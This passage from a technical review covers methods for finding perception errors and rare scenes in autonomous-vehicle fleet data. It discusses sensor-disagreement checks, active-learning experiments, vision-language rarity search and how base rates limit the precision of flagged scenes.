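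Kang and colleagues reported a larger benefit in 2020. On night-time street video, a detector trained on frames selected with their three assertions reached an mAP of 62% with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty-based selection needed. They also filled gaps in the detections automatically and retrained the detector on the filled-in data, which raised its mAP from 34.4% to 49.9% without any human labels. Most of the gaps were therefore probably detector errors.

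### Diagnostic graphs

With more than two sensors, the pattern of disagreements can show which one is probably wrong. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, but lidar and radar agree with each other, a camera error is the simplest explanation. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents this reasoning as a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the failures that could explain its result.

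They tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, plus a module that merges their results. Each of the four produces a list of obstacles, which gives six pairs of lists to compare. For each pair, one test compares the number of obstacles, a second checks for matched obstacles more than 2.5 metres apart, and a third checks for different classes, making 18 tests. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road.

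The simplest rule, which reports an error whenever any test fails, correctly determined whether the system had an error in 89% of cases. The best method for identifying specific failures learned how reliable each test was. It identified failures with 85% precision and 67% recall, but was right about whether there was any error in only 77% of cases, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A data filter only has to pick out the scene, so the simple rule would be the better choice. However, the scenarios were designed to provoke errors, so precision would be lower on ordinary roads.

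Antonante and colleagues also proved how many simultaneous failures the graph is guaranteed to identify. The number would be five if every test failed whenever an output it compares was wrong. It drops to three if a test can pass when both outputs are wrong, and there is no guarantee if a test can pass despite any error.

A scenario with a deer shows this limit. The radar detected the deer, the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the deer came closer, it left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so all the tests passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A data filter would have saved the scene at the first alarm, but a car without radar would apparently have raised no alarm.

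### Errors that raise no flag

A detector that never finds anything has a consistency of 100% under Tung and colleagues' formula. Chen and colleagues exclude objects that the detector misses throughout, and Ramanagopal and colleagues list such objects as a limitation of their method. Overlooking these objects is a serious weakness in a search for novel scenes, because a detector with no class for tree stumps may miss a stump in every frame. A long recording doesn't help much either, because if dark clothing makes the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next 20.

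*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a drive at 10 mph in which the detection confidence fluctuated abruptly when a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. A check over time might have flagged that. In another drive, at 25 mph, all the models tested missed the sign, so neither flicker nor disagreement among them could have revealed the miss.

Objects that the detector finds late are a partial exception. If a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten frames later, a tracker that runs forwards has no earlier box to match and simply starts a new track. A data filter can also track the car backwards through the earlier frames. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues do this, but only over three frames. A longer search would find more late detections, but it would also wrongly flag more cars that had been hidden from view, for example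 behind a hedge.

Sensor faults can look consistent too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults and provides software to imitate them. In one, the lidar freezes and repeats its last good frame, so the boxes stay in place with no gaps or jitter. Comparing the lidar with the camera would reveal the fault once something moved, as would a check that accounts for the vehicle's own motion.

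*TRIM* (2026) looks for missed objects without using any boxes. It summarises the activity inside a lidar detector over a series of frames and estimates whether the detector is missing an object or soon will. On nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames. A monitor like *TRIM* could in principle react to an object that the detector misses in every frame, provided that the object leaves some trace in the detector's internal activity.

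### Mismatches without an error

Detections can flicker and sensors can disagree without any error. A pedestrian may disappear briefly behind a lamp post, and a roof-mounted lidar may detect a child whom a parked car hides from the camera. Sensors also differ in range and field of view. Antonante and colleagues therefore compared only the area that both sensors covered, which removes many harmless flags but also allowed the alarm for the deer to stop.

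Calibration errors mainly affect distant objects. If the software's estimate of the angle between lidar and camera is off by half a degree, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, every projected box moves sideways by about 9 pixels. A pedestrian at 20 metres is 30 pixels wide, so the projected box still overlaps the camera's by 55% of their combined area. At 40 metres the pedestrian is 15 pixels wide and the overlap is only 26%. A check that requires 50% overlap would flag distant pedestrians even when both detectors had found them correctly. Kang and colleagues' assertion is more tolerant because it flags a box only if there is no overlap.

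Timing errors have a similar effect. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, by Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, lists clock drift, irregular delays and network latency as causes. If the camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the lidar data, a child running across the road at 3 m/s has moved 0.3 metres between the two, which is 15 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. If the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole image shifts by 35 pixels. A fleet with this fault would produce a burst of flags in every bend.

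Timing offsets can produce false flags when the software compares separate detectors, but they can cause real errors when one network uses both sensors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested detectors that combine lidar and camera data in one network. Delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced their mAP by up to 88.5%. A sudden rise in mismatches across a vehicle's data is therefore worth investigating, even if most of the individual scenes are uninteresting.

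Small jitter is probably the most common source of low-value flags. Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026), in *Taming Perception Jitter*, describe test drives in which a lidar detector's boxes around parked cars shook so much that the cars seemed to move, one at 7.8 m/s. If a parked car's predicted path crossed the test vehicle's, the test vehicle slowed down or stopped.

Their remedy compares the movement of a box with its expected uncertainty. The detector estimates a variance for each position, and the software splits a short series of boxes into an earlier and a later part:

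z = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average positions in the two parts, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances. If a box moves 0.3 metres and both standard deviations are 0.2 metres, z is 1.1, and jitter could easily explain the movement. If both standard deviations are 0.05 metres, z is 4.2 and the object is probably moving. A filter for position jumps could use the same test to discard small jumps.

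On nuScenes, the test was no better than ignoring slow movement. For vehicles, average precision was 0.94 with the test and 0.95 with a speed threshold. On the road, however, the researchers observed far fewer false movements and unnecessary stops. They had no ground truth for these drives, so they could not measure the improvement or count moving objects that the test wrongly treated as parked.

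They attribute the difference to a group of boxes with noticeable speeds but low z values, which appeared in their own recordings but not in nuScenes. They had only about 16 minutes of labelled driving from their own vehicle to adapt the detector. A fleet operator who sets a jitter threshold on a public dataset may therefore get many more flags on vehicles with different sensors.

### How tracking and fusion remove the signal

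Software that smooths perception for the planner also removes evidence of errors. Chen and colleagues' method for improving tracks fills a gap by continuing the object's recent motion, averages the position over the last few frames, and withholds an object until its track is more than ten frames long. In the five-frame example, filling the gap would insert a box at 612 pixels in frame 3, so a vehicle that logs only the finished tracks would have no gap to flag. At ten frames a second, the minimum track length would also remove an object visible for less than a second, like the motorcycle.

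When Schröder and colleagues' method classifies a car as parked, it sets the car's speed to zero and replaces its position with an average. This helps the planner but has the same side effect of hiding the jitter that a developer would need to find scenes where the detector is unstable.

Apollo runs a detector for each sensor and merges the lists afterwards, so a monitor can still compare them. With early fusion, one network combines the raw or partly processed data and produces a single list, so there are no separate lists to compare. If the camera data show a pedestrian clearly but the network relies on a lidar scan that doesn't, the output contains neither the pedestrian nor any sign of a conflict. The timing-attack study suggests that this is a realistic concern, because its fused detectors relied mostly on lidar.

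Logging the detector's boxes before tracking takes little storage. A box with ten numbers takes 40 bytes, so 100 boxes per frame at ten frames a second take 144 megabytes an hour, a tiny fraction of the raw sensor data. The vehicle can run the checks on this log and keep only the images from around the flagged moments. A system with early fusion has no separate list of boxes for each sensor, so its developers would have to run an additional detector on one of the sensors, either in the vehicle or on uploaded recordings.

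## Labelling experiments: choosing fleet data by uncertainty or rarity

In active learning, a model's outputs help decide which examples people label next. Researchers use it to test whether a score selects useful driving data. They train a detector on a small labelled set, score everything in a larger unlabelled pool, have people label the highest-scoring cases until the labelling budget runs out, and retrain the detector on the enlarged set. They then repeat this with randomly chosen cases and compare the two detectors. In most published tests, the pool already has labels, which the researchers hide until they have selected the cases.

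Such an experiment measures how much the detector improves, not how many errors or hazards the score finds. Suppose a selection of 1,000 objects includes 600 that the detector missed, mostly pedestrians far away or behind parked cars. The score has found 600 errors, some perhaps hazardous, but labelling these objects may barely improve the detector because they consist of only a few scattered lidar points. Labelling 1,000 oddly shaped lorries that the detector recognised correctly reveals no errors, but may help it recognise other odd lorries. The relabelling test by Durasov and colleagues and the video tests by Kang and colleagues have the same limitation.

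### Waymo's search for rare vehicles

Jiang and colleagues used the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains 1,150 lidar and camera recordings of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for 10% of the training recordings and hid the rest. Their labelling budget was 1,268 object tracks, about 3% of those in the pool. They set the budget in tracks because labelling tools let a person label an object in all its frames at once, so the cost depends mainly on the number of tracks.

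They first trained a lidar detector on the labelled recordings, ran it on the pool and used their normalising flow to estimate the density of each predicted box's features. One version then removed boxes that had 200 or fewer lidar points or were 50 metres or more away. They ranked the remaining boxes from rarest to most common. A person checked whether the first box contained a real object and, if it did, labelled the whole track. The software deleted all other boxes that overlapped this track, so that the same object would not count against the budget again in the next frame, and went on to the next box. False boxes did not count towards the 1,268 tracks, so the budget leaves out the time people would need to reject them.

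The dataset has no rarity labels, so the researchers used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones. Regular vehicles, between 3 and 7 metres, make up 96% of the total. In the table, the detector or a stronger auto-labeller supplied labels for the tracks that people did not label.

| Tracks that people labelled | Large vehicles among them | Source of the other labels | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
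|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Detector | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| Random | 2.6% | Detector | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Largest predicted boxes | – | Detector | 0.865 | 0.498 |
| Highest ensemble disagreement | 13.7% | Detector | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Highest ensemble disagreement, with filter | 24.6% | Detector | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Lowest density | 30.6% | Detector | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Worst errors, according to the hidden labels | – | Detector | 0.865 | 0.341 |
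| None | – | Auto-labeller | 0.902 | 0.419 |
| Lowest density | 30.6% | Auto-labeller | 0.906 | 0.533 |
| Lowest density, with filter | 31.9% | Auto-labeller | 0.904 | 0.571 |
| All | – | – | 0.895 | 0.602 |

The ensemble's selection contained about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 in the random selection. Even so, the detector trained on the ensemble's selection was no better than the one trained on the random selection, either overall or on large vehicles.

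### Rare objects and hard objects

Jiang and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing rare objects from hard ones, which are distant or mostly hidden. Ensemble members' predictions differ for both kinds, but more labels help mainly with the rare ones.

The best evidence for this explanation is the effect of the filter, since the two selections use the same ensemble score. With the filter, the number of large vehicles rose from about 174 to 312, and AP on them rose from 0.353 to 0.478. The unfiltered selection already contained five times as many large vehicles as the random one without any benefit, so many of them were probably distant or hidden too.

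The "worst errors" row matters most for a fleet that is looking for hazards. The researchers used the hidden labels to choose the tracks with the lowest product of box overlap and confidence. A missed object has no overlap, so it is chosen first. Although this method ranked tracks by the detector's actual errors, it produced a worse detector than random selection did. A labelling experiment therefore can't show which score finds the most errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian behind a van, developers want to know about it even if the label does not improve the detector.

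The filter is also less suitable for a hazard search than for training. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so on a fast road the filter removes many objects the detector must find. For pedestrians, the researchers lowered the minimum from 200 lidar points to 10 but kept the distance limit.

Rarity did go together with errors in this dataset, as the detectors found a smaller share of objects where the flow's density was lower. When Jiang and colleagues required a box overlap of 70% instead of 50%, even a detector trained on all the labels had an AP of only 0.178 on the rarest 5% of vehicles, compared with 0.730 on all vehicles. However, the rarest tracks included some labelling mistakes and boxes around loading ramps and other vehicle parts, which can lower AP even when the detector is right.

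Size is only a rough stand-in for rarity, since a city bus counts as rare by size and a pedestrian in a Halloween costume does not. Choosing the largest predicted boxes raised AP on large vehicles to 0.498, slightly more than the flow did, but gave a lower overall AP than random selection.

### What the auto-labeller contributes

The auto-labeller combines five lidar frames at a time, links the boxes into tracks and refines them. It learned from the same 10% of recordings as the detector. Without any more human labels, it raised overall AP to 0.902, above the 0.895 the detector reached with human labels for everything. Adding the filtered low-density tracks raised overall AP by only 0.002 but AP on large vehicles by 0.152. In the best results, the auto-labeller therefore accounts for nearly all of the overall improvement, and the choice of tracks accounts for most of the improvement on large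 vehicles.

Jiang and colleagues report no vehicle result for random tracks combined with the auto-labeller, which would be the fairest comparison, but their pedestrian experiment seems to include one. With human labels for a further 10% of the tracks, AP was 0.729 when rare tracks were labelled and 0.705 when random ones were. On the rarest 5% of pedestrians, AP was 0.060 and 0.038 respectively. The flow itself defined which pedestrians were rarest, so this second comparison favours the method.

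The researchers also conclude that labelling a small share of the tracks can match full labelling. With 6% of the remaining tracks labelled, AP on large vehicles was 0.612, compared with 0.602 for full labelling. At the stricter overlap threshold of 70%, however, it was 0.415, compared with 0.458 for full labelling.

### NVIDIA's test against human experts

Uncertainty did much better in a production-scale test by Haussmann and colleagues. Their camera detector had learned from 850,000 images, few of which showed pedestrians or cyclists at night. They used an ensemble of eight detectors to select the 19,000 most uncertain images from 2 million taken at night, alternating between people and bicycles. Human experts independently selected another 19,000. The researchers held back a tenth of each selection for testing and repeated the split three times. The table gives the percentage improvement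 in mean average precision.

| Test images | Bicycles: experts | Bicycles: ensemble | People: experts | People: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | 1.36 | 5.94 | 0.74 | 3.28 |
| From the experts' selection only | 2.28 | 3.18 | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The top row favours the ensemble, because the ensemble selected half of the test images, and these resemble the images that its detector trained on. On the images that the experts selected, the ensemble still did at least as well as the experts, with a clear advantage for bicycles and almost none for people. Its labelling costs were within 5% of theirs.

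Human selection is a different baseline from random selection. Haussmann and colleagues expected the experts to do better than chance, but the experts often chose long runs of similar images from the same video, which wastes labels. The test did not include a random selection of night images, so it can't separate the benefit of using uncertainty from the benefit of adding 19,000 varied night images. The developers also already knew that night was a weakness and used recording metadata to find the pool, so the ensemble only had to choose among night scenes, which is easier than discovering an unknown problem.

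The same researchers compared uncertainty with random selection on their general driving data. After they added 200,000 images to an initial 100,000, selection by mutual information gave a mean average precision of 75.3%, compared with 73.4% for random selection and 72.0% for Monte Carlo dropout. Choosing the least uncertain images gave only 68.0%, so the ensemble's score clearly helped separate more useful images from less useful ones. But the budget was a number of images, and the score tended to select crowded ones, so this method also received more labelled boxes. Waymo avoided this advantage by setting its budget in tracks.

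In a longer run, the benefit shrank from 3.2 points with 300,000 images to 0.3 points with 700,000. This was inevitable because both selections then included most of the 850,000 available images. Training on 300,000 selected images gave 70.9%, compared with 69.0% for all 850,000. When the researchers let the ensemble select images already in the training set, so that some appeared more than once, the result reached 73.2% with only 402,000 different images. Part of the benefit therefore came from training more often on difficult images, which doesn't require new labels. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) also reports benefits from selecting by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for 3D detection on nuScenes.

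### Selecting images or single objects

The results may differ because NVIDIA selected whole images and Waymo selected tracks. If a distant car with a high uncertainty score gets an image selected, people also label the nearer cars and cyclists in it, and those labels may be the useful ones. *IDEAL-M3D* (Meier, Günther and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of selection for detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over a range of labelling budgets, which are measured in objects for both kinds of selection.

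| Selection | KITTI, cars | Waymo, vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 12.97 | 8.07 |
| Images by ensemble disagreement | 13.00 | 7.68 |
| Random objects | 13.53 | 8.19 |
| Objects by ensemble disagreement | 9.07 | 8.79 |
| Objects by diversity (core-set) | 13.82 | 8.84 |
| IDEAL-M3D | 16.18 | 9.02 |

On KITTI, selecting images by ensemble disagreement worked about as well as selecting them at random, but selecting objects this way worked far worse than random selection. A single camera gives little information about the depth of distant objects, so the ensemble members disagreed most about those. As with the hard objects recorded by a different sensor, labelling them did not help much.

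The Waymo results contradict this pattern: selecting objects by disagreement beat selecting them at random. Meier and colleagues suspect that redundancy is the reason, since their Waymo images are video frames 0.3 seconds apart and labelling a whole image often means labelling the same cars again. Redundancy could explain why selecting objects works better than selecting images, but not why disagreement beats random selection of objects. A fleet operator should therefore test a score on the fleet's own data rather than rely on results from another dataset.

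### Near-duplicates and diversity

Ranking images separately by score wastes part of the labelling budget on near-duplicates. If a detector is uncertain about a cargo bicycle in one frame, it is likely to be uncertain about it in each of the next 50 frames too, so images of the same bicycle fill the top of the queue. Diversity selection avoids this by comparing each candidate with the examples already chosen.

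The core-set method repeatedly takes the candidate whose features lie farthest from their nearest labelled neighbour. Haussmann and colleagues multiplied this distance by the uncertainty score:

x* = argmax_x min_c s(x) d(x, c)

Here s(x) is the uncertainty of candidate x, and d(x, c) is its distance from an example c in the chosen set. Suppose the set already contains one frame of the cargo bicycle. The next frame of the bicycle has an uncertainty of 0.9 but a distance of only 0.1, so its value is 0.09. A flatbed trailer with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a distance of 0.8 has a value of 0.40, so the method selects the trailer.

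With batches of 10,000 images, random selection reached 69.7%, uncertainty alone 70.4%, and the best combination of uncertainty and diversity 71.3%. One combination reached 70.2%, less than uncertainty alone, so the benefit depends on the features and the selection rule.

IDEAL-M3D selects by diversity alone. It measures distance with the features of three deliberately different detectors, plus features that describe an object's appearance. On the KITTI test set, a detector trained on 60% of the labels, chosen this way, reached an AP of 18.9% for cars, compared with 19.2% when trained on all of them. But Meier and colleagues warn that the method may select too few objects from extremely rare classes.

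Selecting for diversity also reduces repeated labelling of similar rare objects. Once people have labelled one carnival float, other floats are close to a labelled example and drop down the queue. A car can apply this only if it receives an updated list of examples, but a data centre can update the list after every selection.

### Finding rare scenes through language

Since 2024, several researchers have looked for rare driving scenes using models trained on images and text from the internet. These models have seen far more kinds of object than a driving dataset contains, so they may recognise a difference that the detector's features have lost. In *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, Greer and Trivedi (2024) used CLIP, a network that gives an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. They grouped the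 embeddings of driving images into clusters and treated any image outside the clusters as novel.

The researchers tested the software on sets of 500 similar images with one odd image added. It placed the odd image in a group with at most 87 others, and novel groups averaged 14 images. It was better at detecting that something was present than that something was missing. One scene with a pedestrian among 500 without gave a group of 3, while one scene without a pedestrian among 500 with them gave a group of 88. Some of the apparent false alarms were useful, such as images with condensation on the camera or debris in the road. But the researchers tuned the clustering threshold separately for each set, which a fleet operator could not do without already knowing which image was odd.

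*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the robotaxi company Cruise, used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to describe any uncommon road users in each scene. A second model reduced each description to keywords, and the scene's rarity depended on its least common keyword. If "car" occurs in 50,000 scenes and "detached trailer" in 12, a scene with both is given a count of 12. Averaging the two counts would give about 25,000 and hide how rare the trailer is.

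They used the same Waymo split and budget as Jiang and colleagues, and compared the keywords with disagreement among five detectors. They call this baseline D-REM, which is Jiang and colleagues' name for the flow method, but describe it as an ensemble. For vehicles at least 8 metres long, AP was 38.0% with keywords and 27.1% with the ensemble. For pedestrians up to 1.4 metres tall, AP was 18.7% with keywords and 15.2% with the ensemble, although AP for pedestrians overall was slightly lower with keywords.

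Combining the two signals also worked well, raising AP for small pedestrians to 21.6%. Ye and colleagues selected the scenes that no other scene beat on both scores, removed them from the pool, and repeated this until they reached the budget. A scene could qualify with a high value on either score. The ensemble added information about what was difficult for the detector, which the keywords do not contain.

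Other work uses similar methods to assemble collections of rare scenes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks scenes by how rarely the elements in their written descriptions occur across several datasets. People then checked the results and chose 1,000 scenes. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) runs a vision-language search on consumer hardware, so recordings need not go to an outside cloud service. It reports a marginal cost about 97% lower than that of cloud-based methods.

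### Searching for named objects

Developers can also search for scenes by typing a description. Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *SearchAD*. Over eight months, annotators went through 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and marked 90 kinds of rare object and scene, including people on crutches, boat trailers and open car bonnets. Each of the 30 rarest kinds appears in fewer than 250 of the roughly 345,000 training and validation images. Because people inspected every image, the benchmark can measure recall, which most collections of rare scenes cannot.

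The best model without extra training had a mean average precision of 14.3%. If a class has 100 relevant images, the first 100 results contain about 18 of them on average, and the rest are further down the list. That would still save a lot of work, since fewer than one in a thousand random images would be relevant for the rarest classes. Searching with five example images instead of text gave a mean average precision of only 8.3%. Training another model on the benchmark's labels raised its score for text searches from 9.1% to 12.1%.

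Small objects were a particular problem, and the best model did well partly because it accepts high-resolution images and retains information about where things are in them. Embacher and colleagues also show semantic errors. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for open bonnets returned cars with open boots and doors, and a search for fog returned views through a dirty windscreen.

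### Unknown cases or only describable ones

A text search, like a detector that needs a prompt, requires someone to have already thought of the object. It is still useful after a first discovery, for instance if a car fails to detect a person on crutches and the developers want to know whether this happens often.

Clustering and keyword frequency don't need a query, so they can in principle find something nobody has thought of. *Language-Driven Active Learning for Diverse Open-Set 3D Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes two ways of using them. Open-world exploring looks for unusual images without assuming any classes. Closed-world mining first sorts the images into a fixed list of classes and discards those that seem to fit none of them, which may include the scenes that a search for unknown hazards needs. VLMine has a similar restriction. Its questions cover only vehicles, pedestrians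 and cyclists, and it removes unrelated keywords, so it might miss a mattress in the lane.

An object that is hard to describe can still raise the score. Ye and colleagues found that the model's keywords for such objects were often inaccurate but unusual enough to get the scene selected. Mistakes with common words are more harmful. In one scene, the model mentioned a badly parked van but left out a fire engine.

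Keyword frequency is weak at finding new combinations of familiar things. Heavy rain, glare and a sudden cut-in may all be common keywords, so a scene with all three gets a low rarity score even if they have never occurred together. Like other OOD scores, this score stays low when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian.

These methods are also hard to test on unknown cases, because someone has to decide what counts as a correct find. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, scored 100 hours of European test drives for unusual combinations of speed, weather, lane keeping and collision risk. They had no labels, so they wrote rules for what counted as an anomaly, such as severe rain on a dry road or poor lane keeping in heavy rain. An unexpected scene that fits none of the rules would count as normal. The dashcam benchmark described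 in *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) includes kangaroos, wild boars and drifting plastic bags, which are missing from most training labels, but people had to recognise them as hazards to include them.

A score can also do well on a test by detecting something irrelevant. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) hid parts of driving clips and measured a small network's error in predicting the features of the complete clip. They expected large errors for clips that a person should review. When most of the clips worth reviewing came from two other datasets and all the routine ones came from nuScenes, average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When all the clips came from nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance. The score mainly reflected which dataset a clip came from, and it separated nuScenes from the other two with an AUROC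 of 0.965. If a fleet adds a new camera model, the score could similarly put even the most ordinary footage from the new cameras at the top of the review queue.

Pavuluri and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the same features, using 437 clips that people had marked as worth reviewing or not. Its average precision was 0.50, and six of its ten highest-ranked clips were worth reviewing, compared with three of the novelty score's top ten. These numbers are rough because the test had only 83 clips, 20 of them worth reviewing. The classifier also learned from events that its labellers already considered interesting, and the test doesn't show whether it would detect kinds of events they had never seen.

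## How many flagged scenes are harmless

Hazardous errors are rare, so most scenes flagged in a search for them will probably be harmless, even with a good score. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be, and a few teams have published what people found when they reviewed automatically selected driving scenes.

### What rarity does to precision

The base rate π is the share of all scenes that contain a hazardous error. A score with recall r and false alarm rate f flags a share πr of all scenes correctly and a share (1 − π)f wrongly, so

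precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 scenes, and 100 of them contain a hazardous error. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true base rate. Many published scores perform worse than these two settings.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Hazardous scenes flagged | Harmless scenes flagged | Precision | Hazardous scenes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
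| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 20 |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 5 |

At the stricter setting, 80 of the 10,079 flagged scenes contain a hazardous error. A reviewer therefore finds one in every 126 scenes, compared with one in every 10,000 under random review. The looser setting finds 15 more hazardous errors but adds about 40,000 flags, or 2,667 for each extra error. At one minute per scene, each extra error takes 44 hours of review to find.

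The same formula can be written as odds:

hazardous flags / harmless flags = π / (1 − π) × r / f

At this base rate, half of the flagged scenes would be hazardous only if the recall r were about 10,000 times the false-alarm rate f. At 80% recall, that would allow at most 80 false alarms in a million scenes.

The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because anomalies are much more common in them than in real driving. *AD4AD* (2026) tests anomaly detectors on AnoVox, a set of simulated road scenes in which about 14.8% of the frames contain an anomaly. On AnoVox, a score with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 93%.

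In practice, the upload limit often sets the threshold. If the fleet can upload only 1,000 of its 1,000,000 scenes, the threshold is the 1,000th highest score, and recall is the share of hazardous errors above it. Suppose the scores of harmless and hazardous scenes follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 80% recall at a 1% false alarm rate. The 1,000 uploads would then contain about 52 of the 100 hazardous errors, and reviewers would never see the other 48. Precision would rise to about 5%. If the fleet drove twice as much under the same limit, recall would fall to about 44%.

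### Scenes that people checked

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched a million scenes from Chinese cities for objects they call corner cases. Each object had to block, or be about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. It also had to be either something common driving datasets have no class for or an odd example of a known class.

The software grouped the lidar points above the road surface into objects. It then removed objects that a segmentation network labelled as background, such as buildings or vegetation, and objects that an ordinary detector recognised. The remaining objects were solid things that the detector had apparently failed to recognise, which is a form of disagreement between lidar and camera. About 10% of the scenes contained one. People examined these scenes and kept 1,057 of them, or about 1 in 100.

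The true share of accepted scenes may be higher. While the paper was under review, the team added another 8,711 scenes without stating which recordings they came from. If all of them came from the same 100,000 candidates, people would have accepted about 1 in 10.

Not every accepted object is a danger that the vehicle would mishandle. Most of the objects in the dataset are traffic cones and barriers. But many of the objects do cause perception errors. Even the best standard detector put a box with at least 50% overlap around only 25% of the objects.

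Li and colleagues also measured what their search missed, using 309 scenes that people had selected without it. The search found 64% of the large corner cases and 40% of the medium-sized ones, counting a box as correct at 30% overlap. Two anomaly detectors found 40% and 33% of the large ones. The segmentation step probably causes some of the misses. For example, if the network labels a mattress as road, the software discards it. Stricter settings would save reviewers work but miss more corner cases. When the researchers lowered the permitted overlap with background from 45% to 15%, the number of accepted scenes in which the software still proposed an object fell from 1,040 to 308.

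A second round of automatic sorting can raise the share of useful scenes. In *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, 44.3% of the candidate clips showed normal driving. An AI model rated the difficulty of the candidates, and experts received only clips rated 5 or higher, a level at which the vehicle clearly has to yield, slow down or otherwise adjust. They accepted 82% of these. The experts did not review lower-rated clips, so the number of important events among them is unknown.

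Waymo's figures for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a set of difficult driving scenes, are closer to a fleet's own count of harmless flagged scenes. Waymo searched logs covering millions of miles with hand-written rules and AI models that process images and text. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and reviewers kept 30% of those. But the reviewers were looking for rare and demanding situations, not perception errors. The rules also relied on automatic detection and tracking, so they could easily miss a scene if its only important object was unlabeled.

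The table compares these checks with the one by Kang and colleagues of their rules for flicker, overlapping boxes and sensor disagreement.

| Search | What people checked | Novel | Erroneous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 100,000 scenes | About 1%, in or near the path | Not counted | Not counted separately |
| *WOD-E2E* | 6,888 miles | 30%, rare and demanding | Not counted | Not counted |
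| *nuReasoning* | About 24,500 clips | 82%, rare and requiring a reaction | Not counted | Not counted |
| Kang and colleagues | 50 flags for each rule | Not counted | 88% to 100% | Not counted |

Nobody outside the companies that operate fleets can say how many of a real fleet's flags are harmless, because no operator has published how many scenes its uncertainty or OOD scores flagged, how many of those scenes a person checked, and what shares were novel, erroneous and hazardous. Dataset builders could supply part of the answer. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes their usual procedure, in which software proposes anomalies and experts remove the false positives. But the builders have little reason to keep the rejected scenes.

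Some published precision figures are based on matches with rules, not on people's judgements. Le and colleagues analysed 100 hours of test drives and found that 84 of the 100 segments with the highest anomaly scores matched their hand-written rules, compared with 12 of 100 random segments. Some agreement was inevitable because the rules and the score use the same measurements, including speed changes, rain and lane keeping. The researchers looked at video frames from only the most extreme segments. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that 84 of the scenes were dangerous.

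### Counting what the flags miss

Reviewing only the flagged scenes can measure precision but not recall. *Data-Driven Semi-Supervised Machine Learning with Safety Indicators for Abnormal Driving Behavior Detection* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its labelling, where experts could correct false alarms but could not recover abnormal driving that the first selection had missed.

To measure recall, people also have to review unflagged scenes. In the example with 80% recall, the 989,921 unflagged scenes contain 20 hazardous errors. If reviewers check n of these scenes at random and find no hazardous errors, they can be 95% confident that the share of hazardous scenes is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 20 remain, they would have to review about 148,000 scenes and find none.

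In the rare-object search by Embacher and colleagues, annotators spent more than a minute on each image on average, a total of over 7,000 hours for the whole collection, and at least two passes covered every image. A fleet operator could reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where hazardous errors should be more common, but this would not help much with errors made with high confidence.

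### False alarms on ordinary recordings

Anomaly detectors can raise far more false alarms on ordinary recordings than on benchmark photographs. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) tested four camera-based methods on real drives, scoring them on the lidar points within the front camera's view. With each threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalous points, the methods wrongly flagged between 62% and 78% of the ordinary ones. UNO had the lowest rate, 62%, but its average on four photographic benchmarks is 2.4%. Misalignment between lidar and camera explains part of the difference. These rates are per point, so they don't measure the share of scenes with a false alarm.

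Many benchmarks also score only detections on the road. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that this hides detections elsewhere in the image that would cause false alarms in use. A fleet could restrict its score to the road too, but it would then miss a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

Correctly detecting something unusual may still be of little value. The 2024 survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* warns that edge cases found by data-driven methods may not be realistic challenges for an automated system.

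### How many errors are hazardous

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran a standard detector on BDD100K, a public set of driving photographs. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a car in a region directly ahead. The detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the images, but only about 0.5% of all images contained a hazardous miss, which is about 1 in 80 of the images with a miss.

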